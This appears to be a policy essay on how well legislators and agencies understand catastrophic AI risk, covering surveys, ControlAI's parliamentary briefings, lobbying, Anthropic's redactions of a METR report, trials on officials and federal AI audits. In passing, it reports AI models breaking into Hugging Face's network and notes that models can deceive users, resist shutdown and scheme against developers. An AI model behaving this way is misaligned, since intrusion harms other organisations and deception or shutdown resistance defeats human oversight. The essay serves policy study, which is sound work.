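IST closed its survey six days before OpenAI published its account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have published a formal poll of officials since then. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, but this doesn't show what officials know.

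The closest thing to a poll of officials is an informal canvass by journalists in September. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never or rarely used AI, including Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The canvass cannot show how common such answers would be across Congress, and some members were surprised by them. Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, said he used AI for everything.

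The politicians disagreed about whether using AI matters for legislating on it. Senator Jim Banks said that experience of using it helps. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and did not need to use it to write laws about it, and Pallone's office compared the question to asking whether someone must take heroin to know that it needs regulation. Kaine and Pallone have a point, because an afternoon with a chatbot would teach a legislator very little about how unreleased models behave in safety tests, or how the Commerce Department should license auditors. But people who never use AI may misjudge what it can do. The only AI use Kaine said he knew well was a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong, and he could learn little from that about models that can break into another company's network.

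Some lawmakers volunteered in their answers that they or Congress lacked knowledge about AI, and there is little reason to doubt them. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, which helps set agencies' budgets, said she needed a "primer on AI". Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that Congress had worked out what to do about AI or how much to regulate it.

Public statements suggest that awareness of catastrophic AI risk has spread since July. Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about the breach (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)), and later in September 23 states urged Congress to act (ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026)). In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus. Its founding announcement, quoted in Smalley's *Lawmakers launch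 new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026), names catastrophic misuse and loss of control and says that Congress needs "to better understand these risks". Membership shows that these members are willing to link their names to the subject, but it is not evidence of expertise, because joining a caucus takes little effort.

Events seem to have driven much of this interest. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that senators were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic. But in late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) still described Congress as unlikely to pass anything substantial before the midterm elections. Legislators had heard the warnings by then, so lack of awareness alone doesn't easily explain their inaction.

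### Ignorance or informed disagreement?

The evidence covers the four kinds of understanding very unevenly.

| Evidence | What it records | Kind of understanding it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Specialists' forecasts, priorities and opinions of colleagues | Awareness, some grasp of the evidence; second-hand reports on the ability to carry out options |
| The analysis of congressional statements | What members have said in public | Awareness, imperfectly |
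| HillFaith on Capitol Pulse | Aides' preferences about who should regulate | None directly |
| Axios on the Ohio poll | Legislators' use of AI and their preferences | None directly |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local officials' expectations, preferences and confidence | Awareness of general effects; self-rated readiness to decide |
| Otterbein and colleagues | Whether politicians use AI | None directly, apart from some volunteered admissions |

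The aides' and Ohio polls measure none of the four, because preferring one option is weak evidence that someone knows the alternatives. The Penta Group's much larger survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and staff, described in *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), covers how AI informs their opinions but not what they know about its risks.

Ignorance may not be the main reason officials disagree about AI, because people with experience of the subject disagree too. Most of IST's respondents had experience of AI policy, but their estimates of loss of control ranged widely, and 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede AGI while 39% were sceptical. Researchers also disagree about these questions, so officials who disagree about them may be equally well informed.

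IST's reading of one survey result shows how easily disagreement can be mistaken for ignorance. Of its respondents, 87% thought AI could infer sensitive information from open sources, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats to national security. IST suggests in its press release that a lack of technical expertise may partly explain the mismatch. But respondents could choose only three threats, and someone who understands the capability well might still worry more about biological weapons.

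Biological weapons raise a similar problem. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whom Mauro quotes, was surprised that IST's specialists agreed so much about the risk. She hears more disagreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The difference may arise because the security specialists know more about what hostile groups want, or because they know less about how hard it is to make a weapon. One respondent used specific knowledge of that difficulty to question a popular argument about AI risk, saying that designing a pathogen matters far less than being able to grow, store and spread it.

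Sceptics can fairly complain that measures of "awareness" often reward agreement. If believing in AGI earns a high score, a well-informed doubter ranks near someone who has never heard the term. Several of IST's respondents rejected AGI as a basis for policy, and some argued that companies define it in ways that attract investment. Others said that the government is vastly overestimating the gains from current AI, or that today's models make too many errors for national security work. Officials who hold these views might reasonably spend their time on other dangers. The July incident makes it harder to argue that AI agents are too unreliable to do serious unsupervised damage, but it does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and it has no bearing on the objection about commercial incentives.

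Political values, particularly views on the proper role of government, explain part of the disagreement over policy. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but differed over what government should do about them. But congressional aides' views on mixing federal and state rules did not differ by party, which suggests that the parties do not disagree about every option.

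There is also evidence that some officials know too little about AI. Half of the local officials said they were not informed enough to decide, DeLauro asked for a primer, and IST's specialists described senior colleagues who could not judge vendors' claims. Self-assessments can overstate or understate what people know, and people who learn more about a hard subject sometimes become less confident. Researchers can also hide ignorance when they process the answers. In their main statistical analysis, Hatz and colleagues treated "don't know" as a neutral opinion, which grouped officials who didn't know how AI would affect jobs with those who expected no effect. The significant results held when they reran the analysis without this assumption.

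Very few questions in these surveys had a right answer. The best exception is IST's section on cybersecurity, which 42 respondents chose to complete. Of those who answered a question about what AI agents could already do, 92% said that agents could find software vulnerabilities on their own. OpenAI's models did that in July. These respondents were mostly cybersecurity experts, so their success isn't evidence of what a typical senator or rule-writer knows. A pollster could ask those officials what the models did at Hugging Face, which pending bills would have required OpenAI to report it, and only then whether they support those bills.

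## Briefings, lobbying and experiments: how information reaches officials

Legislators deal with dozens of subjects and have few staff, so what they know about AI depends heavily on who contacts them. Advocacy groups and AI companies ask for meetings, committees call witnesses, and officials increasingly ask chatbots questions. Most of the evidence on how well briefings work comes from the people who give them.

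### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), has run the best-documented campaign to brief legislators on catastrophic AI risk. It started with no contacts in the UK Parliament. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

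ControlAI also asked the parliamentarians to support a short statement. The statement cites the warning by AI scientists and company heads that AI could cause human extinction, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026.

Most of them knew little about AI beforehand. In an earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with it, mainly from occasionally using chatbots for tasks such as drafting a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Many were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist shutdown, and that leading experts do not know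 how to prevent such behaviour. Some people assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

Some of the gaps were not technical. One parliamentarian, after hearing about the risks, replied that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, because that is a board's job. Someone who believes this could understand the models well and still see no need for a law.

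García Martínez attributes most of the ignorance to lack of time. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Hardly anyone in these offices could spend long on AI, although most of the staff who spoke to ControlAI said they wanted to learn more. Many parliamentarians therefore valued a 45-minute briefing where they could ask basic questions.

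Support grew slowly at first. The first ten signatories were the hardest to get because they had no colleagues to point to and took the greatest political risk. The number then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which García Martínez noticed that supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some parliamentarians whom ControlAI had never contacted got involved. Constituents also wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's website, but this seems to have mattered less. More than 10,000 emails from British subscribers produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

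In December 2025, MPs went on to call for a superintelligence ban in debates and ask about extinction risk in committee. Peers raised the subject in two Lords debates the next month, one of them about an international moratorium. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Sobel later introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would make developing superintelligence a criminal offence. It is unlikely to pass, because private members' bills very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

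### What the signatures measure

All this comes from an advocate describing their own work. The parliamentarians who accepted a meeting were probably more curious about AI than those who ignored the invitation, and nobody tracked a comparable group who received no briefing. García Martínez also partly attributes parliamentarians' growing interest to the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development, so some of the signatories might have spoken up without ControlAI.

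An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, co-written by lgonza of the Torchbearer Community, compares the campaign with eight other British ones and ranks it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The assessment is only partly an outside view. It discloses that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer, that the two groups collaborate, and that ControlAI commented on the draft.

Its comparison also depends on the start date. lgonza credits ControlAI with 125 signatories in 16 months, counting from December 2024, which is almost eight a month. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, which gives 20 months and about six a month. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or roughly seven a month. Only about 46 of ControlAI's 125 were MPs. But polls showed that 61% of the public already supported a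 referendum when the People's Pledge began, whereas few people in Parliament had heard of superintelligence. ControlAI was also clearly faster than Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won about 45 parliamentarians a year for a subject they all knew. ControlAI seems to have recruited unusually fast for a new and strange cause, but these figures don't show that it outdid every comparable campaign.

The share of parliamentarians who signed after a briefing rose from a third in May 2025 to about 48.5% a year later. Even at the higher rate, García Martínez's 126 briefings would have produced only about 61 signatures, so many supporters must have signed some other way. The briefings may have improved, or later parliamentarians may have needed less convincing because they saw respected colleagues on the list.

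García Martínez regards a public signature as a verifiable signal that a lawmaker understands the issue, but it is better evidence that the lawmaker is aware of the issue and willing to take a stand. A parliamentarian might sign because they followed the argument, trusted the scientists named in it, or already wanted tougher rules for technology companies. ControlAI's pitch is also deliberately simple. García Martínez advises against dense technical detail, which listeners soon forget, and prefers lines they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". That is sensible advice for reaching a busy MP, but an official drafting an incident-reporting form would need much more technical detail.

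The briefings also favour one policy. ControlAI began by asking for binding regulation and later steered the conversations towards a ban on superintelligence. A parliamentarian who learned the subject this way might be able to explain the case for a ban but not the difference between a licence and an audit.

### Visits to American offices

ControlAI now does similar work in the United States. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide and more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. According to lgonza, the American work took the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff about nine months and included in-person meetings with 18 members of Congress. Most of the American briefings therefore reached aides, whereas 90% of the British ones reached parliamentarians. Aides do not vote, but they draft the questions and amendments, so briefing them may improve a bill as much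 as briefing legislators does.

Another American advocate, quoted by García Martínez, reported that in December 2024 people in at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Some of these offices belonged to members of the Judiciary Committee. In February 2025 the same advocate met a representative who did not know that humans cannot simply read a language model's workings. In April a district office director asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

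These anecdotes are more specific than most survey answers. The staff who were surprised about whistleblowers did not know the law, which a single page could have explained. The representative did not know a basic fact about the technology, and without it, it is hard to see why developers cannot just inspect a model for dangerous goals. But the advocate was arguing that the field should spend more on lobbying, and so had a reason to remember the worst meetings. The advocate also does not give the total number of offices visited, so it is unclear how typical these five were. All the visits took place more than a year before the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, so the same offices may know more now.

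Briefings can also influence whom legislators hear from next, and legislators who depend on one group for their first briefing may come to depend on it for witnesses too. In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the group says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. ControlAI staff testified at the hearings, as did allies from organisations such as the Future of Life Institute.

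### Should a briefing open with extinction?

Advocates disagree about whether to start with the worst case. When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and staff, the MPs and staff predicted that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed it. García Martínez recommends opening with the 2023 statement in which scientists and company heads called extinction risk from AI a global priority, and handing over the list of signatories. Lawmakers ask for proof when they hear the claim from an unknown policy adviser, but when they see Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the AI companies on the list, they ask why those people are worried. Some parliamentarians reply that the companies are exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars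 in shares to do the same.

Critics of this approach can point to a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest and public opinion. In March 2026 it measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on various harms from AI after reading about them. Human extinction came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. Critics conclude that campaigners should lead with harms closer to people's lives.

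The trial is more relevant to petitions and protests than to briefings. A member of the public who finds extinction too remote to act on may still vote for someone who takes it seriously, and a legislator's job includes dealing with remote dangers. There is also little evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from other concerns. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

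A better objection is that the opening may mislead officials about what they are legislating on. A legislator who has learned to equate catastrophic AI risk with extinction might dismiss a law like SB 53, which has a much lower threshold, as irrelevant to the real danger, or reject it because the evidence for extinction is speculative. An official could act on the firmer evidence about cyberattacks without having a view on superintelligence.

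García Martínez suggests keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and using the other 20% to try new arguments. ControlAI could have tested which opening worked better by choosing one at random for each meeting and recording what the lawmaker could explain a month later. Instead, it relied on its staff's impressions of what lawmakers responded well to, and staff usually heard only polite reactions.

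### Companies, lobbyists and chatbots

Several MPs and aides told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that hearing about the risks was refreshing. lgonza used official disclosures to estimate the industry's access to British ministers from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, and counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry or its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI. The science and technology department held 314 of the 530. It had 37 meetings with Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, and 28 with all non-industry groups combined.

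The contrast is less stark than it looks, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, while companies concentrated on ministers. A science minister also needs to meet AI companies to do the job well. But ministers and their officials decide what an AI law says and how to carry it out, and at that department they heard nearly nine industry voices for every one from outside it.

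The advocate quoted by García Martínez counted 299 US federal lobbyists working for four companies in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. Many of them must have spent their time on tax, competition or privacy, so the total overstates the effort devoted to AI. The companies' disclosed lobbying spending has the same problem, because it covers every subject they lobby on. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024. OpenAI, which has fewer other interests, reported $1.76 million, up from $260,000 the year before.

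Companies and investors also planned to give up to $200 million to two super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) to unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI development. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. This money affects what politicians are willing to do more than what they know.

Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. In a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), science committee chair Chi Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic. Clifford had advised the Prime Minister on AI and was to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. More than a month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, she was still asking, in the same letter, what reporting requirements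 applied to such incidents and whether the government thought them adequate.

Officials can now consult AI instead of human advisers. In the Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. According to Hawkins, AI is now level with experts and web searches as a source. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policies (42%) or for writing and editing (40%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% against 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% against 23%).

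The 27% probably understates AI's influence, because a senator who reads an aide's memo may not know that a chatbot drafted it. The survey covers policy topics in general, and nobody knows how many officials have asked a chatbot about catastrophic risk. Those who ask may well get a decent introduction, since much of the research is public. But they would be learning about the AI industry from its own products, which cannot provide information that companies have kept private.

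### What the companies withhold

The clearest example concerns the speed of AI research. If AI systems make AI research much faster, governments will have less time to respond to each new model, and companies' internal models may be far more capable than any the public has seen. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, about 11 weeks of access to internal data and let it interview employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

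Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An official deciding how quickly to set up a regulator would want that analysis, because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

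Public documents alone could have misled a careful reader. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording hid how close the company thought it was to a factor of 2, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those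 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A company's published case can also be weak even when its conclusion is right. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report's original evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". A legislative aide would need time and some training in statistics to catch that.

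British MPs have tried to see the redacted evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that Anthropic's fear of helping its rivals was a reason not to publish the material, but that the company could still show it to a committee in private.

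Byrne is right that the two are different, although a committee would have to show that it could keep the secret. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress subpoena the full report. Either route would address the lack of access, which briefings cannot fix. But the committee would still need technical staff to interpret the report, and without them it might be no better informed after reading it. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together.

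Anthropic's redactions are visible because it gave outsiders access that METR called unprecedented, so they don't show that Anthropic is the most secretive developer. If other companies allow no such assessment, officials cannot see what is missing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, observe that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the companies themselves. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and for free use of their models, so it would struggle to do its work if it fell out with all of them.

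Legislators can get some of this information by questioning people in public. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face break-in in September, as METR's *Updates* records. On 13 October, Byrne's committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. UK AISI and senior officials came last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This order helps MPs who are not experts, because each panel has to answer the one before it and the MPs can see where the accounts conflict.

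### Experiments on officials

A few researchers have assigned information to officials at random, so that their results don't depend on which officials were curious enough to accept a briefing. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) is the closest of these studies to AI risk. Schiff and Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email 7,355 US state legislators about AI policy. Some offices received a plain message about the organisation, and others received one built around either expert information or a story. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links, registered for a webinar or attended it. Expert information and stories each raised engagement by roughly 30% over the plain message, with no clear difference between the two.

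This supports García Martínez's view that a memorable account can hold a legislator's attention as well as a technical one. But few people click on links in unsolicited emails. If three offices in a hundred would have clicked on the link in the plain message, a 30% increase adds about one more. A click also shows only that someone in the office, quite possibly an intern, was curious about the link. It doesn't measure what the legislator learned or already knew.

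*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a much more intensive approach in Congress. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration asks congressional offices what they are working on and puts them in touch with researchers it has trained to answer without lobbying. The trial, on child and family policy, covered 96 offices and 226 researchers. Offices in the programme introduced about 23% more bills containing language about research evidence than the control group did, and rated research about 7% more valuable for understanding issues.

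These results are encouraging because the programme responded to what the offices wanted to know and did not push a policy. But bill language is an imperfect sign of learning, since an aide can add "evidence-based" to a bill or paste in a researcher's paragraph without learning much. The trial also counted introduced bills, most of which never become law, and did not examine whether agencies could have carried them out. Child and family policy has many completed studies for researchers to summarise, whereas on loss of control over AI they would often have to tell the office that experts disagree.

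*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) went furthest towards measuring both belief and action, through experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials gave up tickets in a prize draw to learn the results of studies of early-childhood programmes. They valued larger studies more, and changed their estimates of a programme's effect when they heard the findings. In another, the researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on reminder letters, which earlier research had shown to make people more likely to pay their taxes. More than a year later, informing a mayor had raised the chance that the municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, an increase of about a third.

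The Brazilian result suggests that officials can act on evidence even when their political incentives stay the same. The session gave mayors no new money or powers, and some of them still changed what their governments did. But reminder letters are about as easy a case as exists. They are cheap, they bring in revenue, the idea fits in one sentence, a mayor can order them without asking a legislature, and nobody lobbies against them. Licensing frontier models would require new law, skilled staff and a fight with some of the richest companies in the world, and no completed study shows that it works.

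None of the three experiments measured whether officials understood catastrophic AI risk. Schiff and Schiff recorded interest in AI policy, Crowley and colleagues counted references to research on another subject, and Hjort and colleagues tested beliefs about programmes with known effects. Officials learning about catastrophic AI risk must work with evidence that is incomplete, disputed and partly secret. A good briefing might leave them less certain, and measures of clicks, bill language and adoption would not show that.

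A suitable experiment would not be especially hard to design. An organisation with a list of congressional offices could choose at random which to invite first, then give all of them a short factual test before inviting the rest. Suppose 20% of uninvited aides could identify the bills that would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, and a briefing raised that to 40%. With about 80 offices in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ControlAI briefed more offices than that in nine months with little more than one employee.

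If only half of the invited offices accepted a briefing, the expected difference between the invited and uninvited groups would shrink from 20 percentage points to 10, and the trial would need nearly 300 offices in each group. Congress, with 535 voting members, has slightly too few offices, but the state legislatures, with more than 7,000 members, have enough. The organisers would still have to persuade busy aides who had received no briefing to take the test.

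## Audits and staffing records at federal agencies

Audits and personnel records are firmer evidence than surveys of what officials believe or say they know, because they show which legal duties agencies carried out and which jobs they filled. However, most concern the government's own use of AI or technical staff in general, and hardly any concern people who work on catastrophic AI risk.

These audits and staffing records are still relevant, because a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department would probably face much the same pay scales, hiring rules and security checks. A department that cannot list its own AI systems would probably also struggle to assess a developer's. But an agency can run hundreds of AI tools without employing anyone who could explain why a model behaves differently when it is being tested. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the government's slowness to adopt AI will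 leave it badly prepared for advanced systems. The causes it lists include outdated computer systems and staff who risk a lot and gain little by trying something new. An agency with plenty of expertise could have both problems, so low use of AI is weak evidence that an agency lacks expertise.

### The Stanford audit of 2022

The best-known audit is *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), a Stanford study of three laws from President Trump's first term. The AI Leadership Order of 2019 told agencies to support AI research and to plan how they would regulate AI. The Trustworthy AI Order of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to define AI jobs,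 among other things. The three laws dealt mainly with innovation and public trust, not catastrophic risk.

The researchers broke the laws into 45 requirements and, between late October and mid-November 2022, searched public records for evidence that agencies had met each one. Requirements with a deadline were usually easy to judge because the researchers could check whether a report existed by the due date. For vaguer requirements, such as treating AI as a research priority, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

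| Law | Requirements | Done | Not done | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

These counts follow from the percentages in the paper, although its text gives the number implemented as 11 and its summary table swaps the headings for "implemented" and "not implemented". Agencies had verifiably met about 27% of the requirements. The abstract gives a looser figure, "fewer than 40 percent", which Langevin and others have repeated.

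Outsiders could verify that agencies had met 27% of the requirements, but the true share could be as high as 84% if agencies had also met all 26 unconfirmed ones. The seven requirements that agencies clearly missed are better evidence of failure, and some of them concerned expertise. OPM was supposed to create an occupational series for AI (an official job category with its own qualifications) and estimate each agency's need for AI staff by July 2022. It had done neither when the researchers checked, so the government had no standard definition of an AI job and no official estimate of its shortage of AI workers.

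The AI Leadership Order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI, including a list of the statutes they could use. This part of the audit is the most relevant to catastrophic risk, because an agency that has never looked up its powers over AI will be slow to use them in an emergency. The order did not name the agencies it covered, but of the 41 that the researchers identified, only 5 had published a plan. The Energy Department's plan had "None" in every section, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments, which current bills would put in charge of restricting dangerous models, had published nothing.

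Of 220 agencies that might have owed an inventory of their AI systems, 168 had not published one. Many of these may have had no AI to report, but among 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 had not published an inventory either. Published inventories also had gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory omitted the facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses on travellers, although the border agency had a public website about it.

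Lawrence and colleagues attribute these results to a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, made worse by vague orders. They acknowledge other possible explanations. President Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order weeks before leaving office, so agencies may have expected it to lapse. Agencies may also miss just as many deadlines under laws on other subjects, since few comparable audits of those laws exist.

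Low priority seems to have been part of the reason for the noncompliance. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight departments and agencies, including the Treasury and OPM itself, published an inventory or an explanation within months. They could hardly have recruited many AI experts in that time, so it seems they could have complied earlier but acted only after outside scrutiny.

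### Compliance without specialists

By October 2024 agencies were complying much more often. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of the largest agencies had published either a plan for complying with a White House memo on their own use of AI or a statement that they did not use any. It compares this figure with the 12% of agencies that had published plans under the AI Leadership Order. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the earlier plans were about regulating other people's AI, which is harder, and the earlier list of agencies included some small regulators. Even so, most large agencies can evidently produce a document on time when the White House clearly requires one.

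The agencies brought in few specialists to do this. The memo required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and Stanford HAI found 80 whom agencies had named publicly. Of these, 89% took on the role in addition to an existing job, such as chief information officer. Only one agency had appointed someone from outside government. Just over half of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but few of those had worked mainly on AI.

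The budgets were also small. In their requests for 2025, 65% of agencies asked for no money specifically for AI. The others requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, enough for one or two staff. The main exception was the Defense Department, with a proposed $435 million for its AI office. Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 28 described barriers to using AI responsibly, and shortages of money and expertise were among the most common.

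Serving as chief AI officer does not seem to turn many managers into AI specialists either. The Brookings Institution's *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers and concluded that the role mostly reinforced the careers they already had. One would expect this of a part-time title, since an information technology manager who also signs off AI plans for a year or two still mainly manages information technology. The group is small, though, and their later jobs are only an indirect sign of what they learned.

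The newer inventories give agencies some practice for an AI safety law, because they require staff to document how they control risky systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, broadly meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for an important decision. They had to describe the testing, monitoring and appeals process for each, but some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use.

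That is a poor result for agencies reporting on systems they run themselves. A regulator of frontier developers would have to get similar facts from companies with reasons to withhold them. Contractors had worked on 72% of the systems in full use for which agencies gave development details, so some staff may not have known the answers. Others may have left boxes blank because nobody penalised them for it.

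### Three of ten posts at the Pentagon

The Defense Department has far more money for AI than other agencies, but it has also left safety posts empty. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads its work on "Responsible AI", the department's term for making military AI lawful, reliable and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress of 14 October 2026, concluded that the office had staffing and coordination problems. The office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts as of February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

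Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises GAO's account of how this happened. A 2023 memo had authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the officials had other priorities, and it still has no charter. During that time, the Air Force had trouble learning how other parts of the military managed their AI. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete.

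The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, or 126 for each of the three filled posts. The three officials do not have to review all of these, because the armed services have their own Responsible AI leads. But even a full central team of ten would have been small, and the uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents, where mistakes could kill people.

The evidence suggests that the three-in-ten figure reflects a lack of priority at the Pentagon more than an inability to find AI experts. The office had permission to create the jobs, and its officials blamed the restructuring, not a lack of applicants. A hiring freeze probably contributed. On 28 February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the department from filling any vacant civilian post without his approval, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian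 workforce, watchdog finds*. Settling the question would require knowing how many people applied for the seven vacant posts and whether the office advertised them.

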